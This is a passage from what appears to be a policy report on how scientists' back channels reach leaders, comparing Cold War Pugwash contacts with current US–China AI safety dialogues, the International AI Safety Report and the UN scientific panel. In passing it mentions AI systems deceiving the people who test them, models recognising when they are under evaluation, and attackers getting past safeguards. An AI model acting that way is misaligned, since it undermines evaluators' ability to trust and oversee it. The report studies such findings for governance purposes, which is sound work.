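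The documents are therefore much better evidence that Soviet officials heard the argument than that it changed their decisions. The scientists probably helped Soviet specialists understand the American argument before the official talks began, and may have saved the negotiators time. A Politburo record in which a leader cited Millionshchikov or Artsimovich would be much stronger evidence that the scientists influenced decisions. Without one, it is reasonable to credit them with contributing to the treaty but not with causing it.

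### The 1967 message to Hanoi

The Vietnam channel, which opened at the Paris Pugwash meeting of June 1967, reached leaders much faster than the missile defence argument had, but it still failed. Herbert Marcovitch, a French microbiologist, offered to go to Hanoi with his friend Raymond Aubrac, who had hosted Ho Chi Minh at his home in 1946. In late July they met Ho and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong, who said that talks could follow if the United States stopped bombing, even if it did not announce the halt. Marcovitch and Aubrac reported this to Kissinger, who passed it on to the US government.

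In August the Johnson administration gave the intermediaries a reply to deliver, offering to stop the bombing on the understanding that productive talks would follow promptly and the assumption that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the pause. Shortly before they were due to deliver it, American aircraft bombed Hanoi heavily. North Vietnam refused the intermediaries visas, so they gave the message to its representative in Paris. In September Hanoi rejected the offer as conditional, and in October the representative stopped seeing them. The main American record is in the diplomatic volumes of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war.

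In Moscow that December, Kissinger came close to explaining the failure. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences minutes, he conceded that escalating the war while making peace proposals was unhelpful. He said the least an intermediary could ask was that the United States not escalate while he carried its message. He still hoped that another go-between, perhaps the Soviet Union, could find wording that let both sides save face. Millionshchikov replied that private mediation had already failed, and that no intermediary could succeed until Washington showed it wanted a settlement.

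Both men had identified real problems, but Millionshchikov's was probably more serious. Marcovitch and Aubrac had spoken to Ho in person, and Johnson had approved the reply, so access was as good as an unofficial channel could provide. The two governments still disagreed about whether North Vietnam had to promise anything in return for a halt to the bombing.

### How the scientists lost access

President Nixon inherited the Science Advisory Committee and came to distrust it. In 1969 several former members publicly opposed his missile defence plan. The following year Richard Garwin, who was still a member, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner the administration wanted. Advisers with access to secret information who criticised the president's programmes in public were useful to Congress, but Nixon regarded them as disloyal.

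In January 1973 President Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee and moved the job of science adviser out of the White House to the director of the National Science Foundation, who already had an agency to run. Senator Henry Jackson thought the arms control agency's negotiators had conceded too much to Moscow, and the administration cut the agency's budget by about a third and replaced many of its senior staff. Neither change needed a new law, so American scientists lost much of their formal access within a few months.

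Two of the most important Soviet participants died in the same period, Artsimovich on 1 March 1973 and Millionshchikov on 27 May. Other academicians could replace them at meetings but did not have their years of experience with Doty and Wiesner or their standing with Soviet leaders.

Some Americans could still reach Kissinger. Garwin told Peace Magazine that he used to talk with Kissinger in his office before going to Moscow with Doty's group. But the group's sponsor, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, could no longer support it, and the meetings lapsed in the mid-1970s. Kissinger left office in January 1977, three years before CISAC took the group's place.

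## How AI experts reach leaders in Beijing and Washington

### Lectures, letters and committees in Beijing

The most direct way for a Chinese scientist to reach the country's leaders is to lecture them. The Politburo regularly holds two-hour study sessions on subjects that the party's general secretary considers a priority, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. On 25 April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured on AI. According to the official readout, he explained the subject and made proposals, the members discussed it, and Xi Jinping then gave a speech.

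It was the first such session on AI since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. Xi talked mostly about gaining an advantage in AI and improving Chinese chips and software, but he also called for new laws and for monitoring of AI's risks. The readout does not give Zheng's proposals, so outsiders cannot tell whether he influenced the passage on risks. Zheng has no known role in IDAIS, and ideas from its meetings would have had to reach him through someone else.

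Xue Lan, who signed two of the IDAIS statements, has lectured the Politburo three times, in 2003, 2011 and 2019. The Tsinghua SDG Institute, which he co-directs, lists the subjects as science and technology policy, emerging industries and emergency management. None of the lectures was about AI safety, though emergency management is fairly close to how a government should handle an AI accident. Xue also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

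Andrew Yao wrote to Xi in 2024 about his twenty years of teaching and research in China. Xi's reply, which the state news agency reported that June, praised Yao's work and urged him to train more innovative scientists. Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024) does not mention AI risk, although Yao had by then convened two IDAIS meetings. A few weeks after the report, Yao said publicly at a conference in Shanghai that people would certainly be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI.

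Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has the best record of the five. He took part in the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. On 11 February 2026 he briefed a State Council study session on AI. Premier Li Qiang chaired the session, and Vice Premiers Ding Xuexiang and Zhang Guoqing took part. In Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026), Li talks mainly about industrial growth and large-scale use, with a short passage on laws, standards and ethics. Another Shanghai scientist, Qiao Yu of Pujiang Laboratory, spoke before Xi on 30 April, but according to an official report the subject was basic research.

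Zhou can also work through technical standards. In March 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, put him in charge of a new working group on the subject. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reports that his four deputies come from state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the first meeting Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and getting countries to recognise each other's test results. An idea from a foreign dialogue could become part of a Chinese standard through this group without Xi hearing of it.

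Fu Ying relies on her former position as a vice foreign minister, and she knows how the Foreign Ministry works and what kind of paper it can use. Asia Society reports that the ministry depends heavily on outside experts for AI, including the Tsinghua institute where Xue is dean and Fu is honorary dean. If she has discussed AI with Xi or Li, neither side has made it public.

### Signs of influence on Xi

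Four of these five people have addressed China's top leaders in person or by letter, but only Zheng and Zhou are known to have done so about AI. Any other claims about the experts' access or influence are inferences. Based on one of Xi's speeches, Singer and colleagues think the experts behind the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes, "may be influencing" the leadership.

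A similarity in wording gives their suggestion some support. In 2021 the committee that Xue chaired published ethical norms calling for AI to be always under human control. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that laws, monitoring and emergency systems should ensure this, using almost the same words in the translation that MIRI quotes. However, a ruling party so concerned with control has little need for a professor to suggest the idea. China's ambassador to the United Nations had already warned in 2023 that AI could become a "runaway wild horse", and Ding warned of "reckless competition" in January 2025, a year before he heard Zhou's briefing.

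Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, offers better evidence in ChinaTalk's May 2026 interview *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. In September 2025, Chinese regulators had updated their main framework on AI risks, giving more space to misuse and loss of control. Sheehan asked people involved what this meant, and they told him that the subject was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. This is roughly what one would expect if experts had raised a question without yet persuading anyone of the answer.

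Singer and colleagues believe that the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. If so, scientists like Yao and Xue gained a platform because they were useful abroad, and their access could shrink if Beijing lost interest in those discussions.

### Advisers in Washington

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the best-known White House adviser on AI for most of President Trump's first year back in office. Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, helped write the 2025 AI Action Plan. Both focused on promoting the American AI industry. Sacks left his post in March 2026 when he reached the 130-day limit for special government employees, and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. That council is a distant successor to the committee of mostly academic scientists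 that Nixon abolished.

In July 2026 Asia Society expected the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to play an important role in managing the talks with China. Trump had put him in charge of the trade negotiations with China, which led to the AI dialogue, although the Treasury has never had a major role in AI policy. Bessent also had a long-standing interest in AI and worried that criminals would use it to attack banks. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had a large part in drafting the June 2026 executive order on frontier models, and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted a major role in assessing those models.

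There is little public sign that the Western scientists who convene the dialogues have comparable access to this administration. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic. By 2026 Anthropic was briefing officials on a new model, while the two professors could offer only their published work and judgement. In April 2026 Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined a public panel on the existential threat of AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, who has no influence over Trump's policy. Asia Society says that American officials, including those who test models, have not engaged seriously with China's safety researchers, even when both attended the same international meetings.

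### The reversal of spring 2026

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on President Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Vance and others "openly mocked" the idea of AI safety. An American scientist returning from a dialogue with a proposal for talks would therefore have had almost nobody to give it to.

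Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model released only to a limited group, changed this within a few weeks. It could find security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Gewirtz said the administration began to take the danger more seriously after Anthropic started briefing people on what Mythos could do, because the capability was no longer a prediction. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry said they had agreed to start an official dialogue on it. On 2 June Trump signed the executive order, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release.

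Trump only partly changed his mind. When Fox News asked him about guardrails, he said they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other", then added that he wanted some. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals.

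Anthropic had this effect despite being unpopular with the White House. In April, the White House forced out Collin Burns, the new head of the government's model-testing centre, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. Officials seem to have listened to the company because it had a dangerous model and could show them what the model did. Academics had warned about AI-enabled cyberattacks for years, and their warnings may have helped officials understand the briefings, but nobody has documented this.

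The government also needs the companies' cooperation more than it needs the professors'. Testing before release is voluntary, so a company that falls out with the administration can stop sharing its models, whereas a professor would only lose access to officials. Bessent has called Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "very good partners". But the companies are biased advisers because they sell the systems they describe. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wants the government to use their expertise while keeping their interests in mind.

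In Beijing, as in Washington, a striking model has brought access to leaders faster than scientific reputation has. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping within weeks of the company releasing its R1 model in January 2025. The reasons for access differed between the capitals, though, since Liang's success mainly encouraged Chinese leaders to speed up AI development.

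### Divided responsibility

Suppose a group of American and Chinese scientists has designed a test of whether a model can break into a power grid's computers without human help. The group wants both governments to run the test before a company releases a model. Asia Society lists five things a government needs to act on a proposal like this: technical evaluation, national security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorisation. No single agency in either country has all five.

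In Washington, the scientists might start with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it examine theirs. But CAISI cannot delay a release, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented the new executive order. The NSA could run the test in secret, but Chinese scientists would probably not work with an American intelligence agency. The State Department's arms control bureau could negotiate an agreement, but it does not test models.

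Bessent could take the proposal to Trump, but he has few staff for this work and would have to ask the other agencies whether the test was any good. The executive order also requires the security agencies, working with CAISI, to set a classified benchmark for dangerous cyber capabilities. This has made sharing harder, because they could not discuss that benchmark with Beijing.

The Chinese scientists would have just as much trouble. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad but lacks the technical staff to judge the test and the rank to impose it on other ministries. The Cyberspace Administration already clears generative AI services before their public release, so it could add the test to its requirements. The agency answers to a party commission that includes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and Asia Society expects AI warnings sent through this channel to reach the top quickly. Ding oversees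 science, technology and economic planning, and might worry that the test would slow growth. The Ministry of State Security, the police and the army would all have some claim to be consulted.

Asia Society calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap" because the people who understand the models are not the people who can give orders. In China the division is partly deliberate, because Xi has spread responsibility for AI across several senior leaders. A reorganisation that puts one of them in charge therefore seems unlikely.

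The gap is only a partial explanation. Washington went from Anthropic's briefings to an executive order in about two months, so a divided government can act quickly once the president's closest advisers are alarmed. Asia Society also accepts that mistrust between the two countries is a more basic obstacle. The gap probably does most harm in ordinary times, when no senior official is pushing for action and a sound proposal has no set route to decision-makers. Cold War scientists in Washington could at least take such a proposal to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

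### The Geneva talks

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue "helped lay the groundwork" for the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. This is the most ambitious claim made for today's unofficial dialogues, but they do not explain how the dialogue helped. They also describe the talks as focused on military uses of AI, whereas both governments described them more broadly, as covering AI's risks, safety and governance.

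Some circumstantial evidence supports this. The dialogue had been running since 2019, and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua was the Chinese partner. Ryan Hass of Brookings and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, published an article called "Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue" about five weeks before the Geneva talks. Officials preparing for the talks could easily have read it. But Biden and Xi had already agreed to the talks in November 2023.

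Gewirtz credits officials. He told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration pushed hard to get AI safety onto the leaders' agenda and that China at first gave it the "cold shoulder", partly because of American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also raised it with the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi. Gewirtz said Beijing changed its position when it saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking. He did not mention Track II, but he was one of the officials involved and had reason to remember their work best, so his silence does not prove that the unofficial meetings were irrelevant.

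The talks themselves weaken the claim. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, with support from science, planning, internet and industry officials. Geopolitechs reports that the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, including those on chips. Both sides called the discussion constructive, but they produced no joint statement and no project.

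Singer, like McGuire, blames a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats, while Asia Society blames a lack of technical capacity and authority on both sides. The two accounts can both be true if the American experts attended but did not lead, and if nobody present could make commitments on behalf of the agencies at home.

Hass had been in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue for five years when he complained that the two sides had expected different agendas. If the dialogue had laid the groundwork, it should have helped settle the agenda before anything else. It may still have helped some officials better understand what the other side meant by certain terms, or made an official meeting seem less risky. Those contributions would be useful, but much smaller than the claim implies.

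Edelman told Brookings that no Track II "can ever claim it has more access than a Track I". Because he had an interest in defending the dialogue's influence, his statement is a more reliable guide to its access than outsiders' praise.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of July 2026, Asia Society considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The understanding included no way to verify either side's compliance.

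The United States had already adopted this policy for its own weapons in 2022, so the new part was China's agreement. Crediting a dialogue with the statement would therefore require evidence that it helped persuade people in Beijing. No participant or official seems to have said publicly that one did, and Gewirtz's account of how AI reached the leaders' agenda does not cover the statement. Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security may well have discussed the idea, but so may several other groups. The evidence is weaker than for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, where a Soviet diplomat at least recalled putting scholars' messages in the file.

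The same caution applies to a more recent overlap. In 2026 Brookings published a report from the dialogue on the risks of AI in the hands of non-state actors, and in May Bessent said the new official talks were meant to address those same risks. He may have taken the idea from the report, but he could also have come to it independently. Sheehan thinks that American discussions of AI safety turn to terrorists very readily, and Mythos had just given the Treasury a reason to worry about criminals.

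### The routes compared with those of the Cold War

The table below counts the people or bodies between an expert and a national leader on the shortest plausible path. Only the Cold War paths carried messages that participants later described. For most of today's paths, the count shows how an idea could reach a leader.

| Route today | Steps in between | Depends most on | Nearest Cold War route |
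|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing the Politburo or State Council | None | An invitation from Xi or Li | Wiesner to Kennedy: none |
| Tsinghua experts through the Foreign Ministry | At least two: an official and the minister | Xue and Fu | Scholars' messages to the Politburo: three, ending with Gromyko |
| Zhou's standards group | At least three: TC260, the Cyberspace Administration and Cai Qi | Zhou | Shchukin in the Military-Industrial Commission: steps unknown |
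| American dialogue members to Trump | At least two: an agency official and a senior adviser such as Bessent | The senior adviser | Doty to Johnson: at least one, such as Foster |
| American companies to Trump | One: Bessent or another senior official | Having a model that worries officials | No close equivalent |

Chinese experts are formally at least as close to their leaders as Soviet scientists were to theirs, but the most direct route is also the hardest for them to use because the leaders choose the subject and the speaker. Wiesner worked in the White House and could raise a Soviet colleague's idea when he thought it mattered, whereas Zhou had to wait for an invitation, which was to talk about AI development.

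American academics are further from the White House than they were during the Cold War. Under Trump, the professors in IDAIS have no equivalent of the President's Science Advisory Committee, and former officials such as Hass and Edelman have to go through their successors.

Several of today's routes would be hard to repair if one person left. Bessent has a role in the AI talks largely because Trump gave him the trade negotiations, so the Treasury might not keep that role under a successor. The Geneva channel and the State Department post that had helped run it both ended with the change of president in 2025. When Doty lost his Pentagon contact in 1967, he could at least ask who would take over the job. On the Chinese side, Yao is about 80, and few others have both his scientific standing and a letter from Xi.

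Ideas can reach leaders faster now, at least in principle. The argument against missile defence took about two years to get from Udaipur to the Politburo. Zhou briefed Li less than seven months after the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, although there is no record that he passed on anything he heard there.

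## The International AI Safety Report and its standing with governments

An adviser with access to a leader usually presents only one country's interpretation of the evidence. The International AI Safety Report is meant to give officials in Beijing, Washington and elsewhere the same account of what AI systems can do, which dangers scientists have documented and where scientists still disagree.

### How the Report is made

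On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, the countries attending, which included China and the United States, agreed to support an independent "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that Britain's science and technology department commissioned him to chair the writing group.

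The UK government published the rules in February 2024, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give Bengio the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. He also appoints senior advisers, who are mostly well-known researchers. Each country that attended the summit can nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report. A secretariat handles administration and collects the panel's comments. Its staff come from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

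According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The writers then sent a full draft to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and a group of companies and civil society organisations, and made the changes they thought appropriate. Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report.

Governments therefore choose the panel members but do not approve the text. Suppose the Chinese member objects to a sentence about AI systems deceiving the people who test them. Under the 2024 rules, he can argue against it at a panel meeting, and Bengio and the secretariat must look for wording that everyone accepts. If they fail, Bengio decides. The member then sees a near-final version and can have his disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix, but he cannot remove the sentence. These rules formally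 covered only the first report, but the second edition gives the chair and writers the same control.

The International AI Safety Report was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. But the IPCC's member governments approve the summary of each report line by line. Approval is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government that has accepted every line cannot easily disown the findings later. No government has accepted any line of the AI report, so a minister can ignore it without contradicting anything the country's panel member agreed to.

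The same press release calls the Report "mandated by more than 30 countries", including China and the United States. This is accurate only in that those countries asked for the Report. Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even of the chair.

One objection to this arrangement is that it gives one scientist a great deal of power. Bengio has warned publicly that AI could threaten human survival, and he chooses the people who assess that risk. But he has not chosen only people who agree with him. The 2026 writers included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, and the senior advisers included his colleague Arvind Narayanan, both well-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI. The first edition said that its contributors still disagreed on several major questions.

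A suspicious government might also see the Report as a British product. The Crown owns the copyright, and the two full editions are numbers 2025/001 and 2026/001 in a British ministry's research series. Britain has agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find it a permanent international home. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page that accompanied the first edition, says there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This must mean that neither controlled the content, since companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed the draft and government nominees commented on it.

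### The editions and who represented each country

| Publication | Date | Countries on the panel | Chinese nominee | American nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 30 | Zeng Yi | Saif Khan |
| First edition | January 2025 | 30 | Zeng Yi | Saif Khan |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 30 | Zeng Yi | Abby Warren |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 30 | Zeng Yi | Abby Warren |
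| Second edition | February 2026 | 29 | Zeng Yi | None |

Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while both Americans worked for the Commerce Department. For the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed only the department, but the Jersey Evening Post's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* named Khan. The names beside the two updates come from the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a list of panel members dated 4 July 2025. The United States is the only country that was on the first edition's panel but not on the second's.

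The first edition had 96 contributors and covered a wide range of risks, including bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment. The second focuses on risks from the most capable systems and includes new scenarios and forecasts that draw on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

Keeping the evidence current has been difficult from the start. Work on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out the next month, OpenAI published early results for a model called o3, which did much better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and reasoning. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) therefore includes a note telling readers that AI had improved since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

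The updates were a response to this problem. The October update on capabilities (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) said that important changes could happen within months or even weeks. It reported that, in a year, the tasks a leading system could complete half the time had grown from those that would take a person 18 minutes to those that would take more than two hours. The November update on safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) found that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past them about half the time.

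### The American withdrawal

The Trump administration stayed on the panel at first. In March 2025 the US standards agency told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. Four months later, Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, was still listed on the panel.

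American officials also commented on drafts of the second edition, but the United States declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's question about the decision, and no American official seems to have explained it publicly since.

The administration may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies. The second explanation fits better with its other decisions, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. Officials who objected only to particular findings could probably have asked for a note of dissent. But this evidence is circumstantial, and an official who disliked the whole subject of AI safety might not have wanted even a dissenting note in the report.

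Backing the Report would have committed Washington to very little, since panel members do not endorse any policy. The practical loss is in access. The British list says members "will share and promote the findings" in their own countries, and since February 2026 nobody in the American government has had that job. Khan, who had been an adviser to the commerce secretary, could have taken a finding to someone with authority in very few steps.

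American scientists and companies took part even after their government withdrew. Stuart Russell stayed on as a senior adviser, and OpenAI reviewed the second edition, though it had not reviewed the first. The Center for Strategic and International Studies held a public seminar on the Report in Washington on 10 February, a week after its release. The Report therefore has some standing among American specialists.

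The Report seems to have much less standing with officials. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February about growing evidence that criminals and states were using AI in cyberattacks, but there is no public sign that officials used the Report in drafting the June executive order.

### Citation and endorsement in Beijing

China has kept its place on the panel throughout, and its nominee, Zeng, also takes part regularly in IDAIS. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers to both editions, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write both. None of them is a serving official. By nominating a professor, Beijing can see the drafts without having to answer for his comments on them.

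Chinese companies are less involved than Chinese academics. Zhipu reviewed the first edition, but no company from mainland China is listed among the second edition's industry reviewers. The United States put Zhipu under export restrictions the same month the first edition came out, though there is no evidence that this is why Zhipu is missing from the second edition's list.

Of the several forms of Chinese attention to the Report, newspaper coverage is the weakest evidence of its standing. Xu (2026) covered the Washington seminar at length in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, an article for the state-owned *China Daily*. Xu emphasised China's part in the Report and picked out passages that reflect well on the country, such as its 24.2 per cent share of notable models in 2024 and the voluntary safety commitments of 17 Chinese companies. A state newspaper has an obvious reason to print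 such passages, whether or not the government accepts the rest of the Report.

A university commentary is slightly better evidence, because it suggests that specialists think the Report is worth their colleagues' time. In *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, written for Fudan University's centre on AI governance, Liu and Yuan (2026) describe the Report as a comprehensive summary and ask whether people have become safer in the past year. Both are research assistants and do not speak for the university or the government.

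The most significant Chinese use of the Report so far is an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-linked foreign policy institute that foreign analysts associate with the Ministry of State Security. It appeared on 13 May 2026, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the essay cited the Report to argue that AI is advancing quickly and that managing its risks has become a global issue. It gave Mythos as an example. It also argued that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world towards effective governance.

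The citation is substantive because the essay uses a finding from the Report as a premise. But the newsletter warns that such essays do not reflect official policy, and the conclusion about leadership by two great powers was the institute's own. The Report was also convenient for an essay published during a summit, because an American reader could not dismiss it as Chinese propaganda and its conclusions about fast progress supported Beijing's case for being treated as an equal.

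Official use would be even stronger evidence, such as a ministry adopting one of the Report's definitions in a standard or a leader relying on one of its findings in a speech. No published Chinese framework or leader's speech seems to have done either. The clearest connection is in the opposite direction, as the 2026 Report discusses China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Regulators gave loss of control more space in that framework eight months after the Report's first edition appeared, but they could have taken the subject from many other sources.

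The Report thus has more visible standing in Beijing than in Washington, at least with people close to government. How much it affects decisions in Beijing is unknown. China has also given up nothing by participating, because the Report recommends no policies and the Chinese government has never had to say which findings it accepts.

### The UN's scientific panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body to assess the evidence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The secretary-general selected its 40 members after an open call for candidates. No more than two can have the same nationality. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the Assembly appointed the members for three years from 12 February 2026, and that China and the United States have two each.

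Each government involved in the Report picks its own adviser, who comments on other people's writing. At the UN, governments vote on the list of scientists responsible for the assessment. The UN panel can therefore claim a mandate from nearly every country, whereas the Report can claim one only from those that Britain invited to Bletchley.

The United States openly opposed the UN panel. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat said the UN was exceeding its role. American scientists still serve on the panel, including Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, who works on AI for scientific discovery, according to the UN's *Panel Members*.

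The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before 193 countries met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It covers seven areas, including health, education, human rights and child safety, so it is much broader than the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) highlights the panel's central difficulty, which is that by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. In February, Bengio and colleagues had called almost the same problem the "evidence dilemma".

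The resemblance is unsurprising because Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist, also belongs to the UN panel and is a senior adviser to the Report. Participants in a July meeting that Brookings summarised thought international forums were converging on the same AI risks, partly because of the two reports. Some of that convergence may come from governments hearing from the same scientists through both reports. A government that lost confidence in Bengio would also have a reason to doubt the Report, the UN panel and IDAIS.

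In Geneva, the United States took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Together with the June executive order and the planned talks with China, this suggests that by the summer the administration had become willing to discuss AI's dangers but still did not want an international body to assess them.

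China's support for the UN panel is easier to document than its support for the Report, because China voted for the panel's members. Its state news agency also carried Bengio's warning that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI. Besides supporting the UN panel, China has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up.

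Other governments may want something different from both reports. Brookings found that in the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A narrow account of frontier risks is probably less useful to a government mainly worried about having no computing power. The UN panel gives that problem more attention. It estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

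### What the Report adds to a dialogue

For an unofficial dialogue, the Report is most useful as a source of shared terms and evidence. Suppose an American wants to convince a Chinese colleague that testing a model before release is not enough. If she cites an American company's own tests, he may suspect the company of advertising its product or arguing for restrictions on its rivals. She can instead cite the Report's finding that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them. Her colleague knows that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang advised on the text, so the two can move on to discussing what to do about the finding.

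Contributors who also take part in dialogues, such as Singer, Yao and Zhang, can present the evidence there. They can explain why the writers chose a cautious phrase or left out a disputed study, which a reader could not learn from the published text.

The Report cannot replace those conversations. An American official who reads in it that loss of control is a serious concern does not learn whether the Chinese government would pause a training run because of it. The official would need to ask someone in confidence who was able to speculate. The review process includes some private discussion, but it is about wording, and the United States no longer takes part.

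The Report also does not say what governments should do. For example, it explains that tests before release have become less reliable, but it does not propose that anyone delay a release. Specific proposals have to come from elsewhere, such as the IDAIS statements. There is good reason for this restraint. Beijing and Washington disagree strongly about open-weight models and export controls, and a Report that took sides could easily have lost China's support as well as that of the United States. The UN panel's co-chairs also declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise their work.

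A more serious weakness is that the writers, like the professors in IDAIS, depend on what companies choose to reveal. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an industry advisory council and up to three experts with industry ties in each working group, partly to keep the panel informed about new risks. Companies already review drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but a reviewer from OpenAI can correct errors in them without mentioning an unreleased model.

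The evidence also goes out of date quickly. According to Brookings, the UN panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size about every four to seven months. At that rate, they would grow three- to eightfold in the year between editions. The Report is therefore a better guide to which dangers exist than to how close they are.

### Cold War counterparts

The UN, unlike Pugwash and the other scientist channels, produced something like the Report. In December 1955, amid public alarm about fallout, the General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation. Fifteen governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, each appointed a scientist to represent them. The committee collected measurements of fallout from around the world, reviewed research on its effects and published its first report in August 1958. Soviet representatives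 wanted the report to call for an immediate end to nuclear tests, but the majority refused to include a political demand.

The 1958 committee had two advantages over Bengio's writers. Its members represented their governments and adopted the text themselves, so Washington and Moscow had both accepted the basic figures. Independent scientists could also measure what the committee was studying. A laboratory in Sweden or Japan could test rain and milk for radioactive strontium without asking either superpower for data, whereas outsiders need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

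The Geneva meeting of July and August 1958 is a second, less encouraging comparison. Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met as official delegates to decide whether secret nuclear tests could be detected. They agreed on a worldwide network of about 180 monitoring posts, and negotiations on a test ban began that October. In January 1959 the Americans presented new data from underground explosions, which suggested that the network would miss many more tests than the experts had thought. The Soviet side accused them of trying to undo the agreement. The scientists had not agreed on how to revise their findings, and the dispute continued until the 1963 treaty, which did not cover underground tests.

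## The network of AI safety institutes

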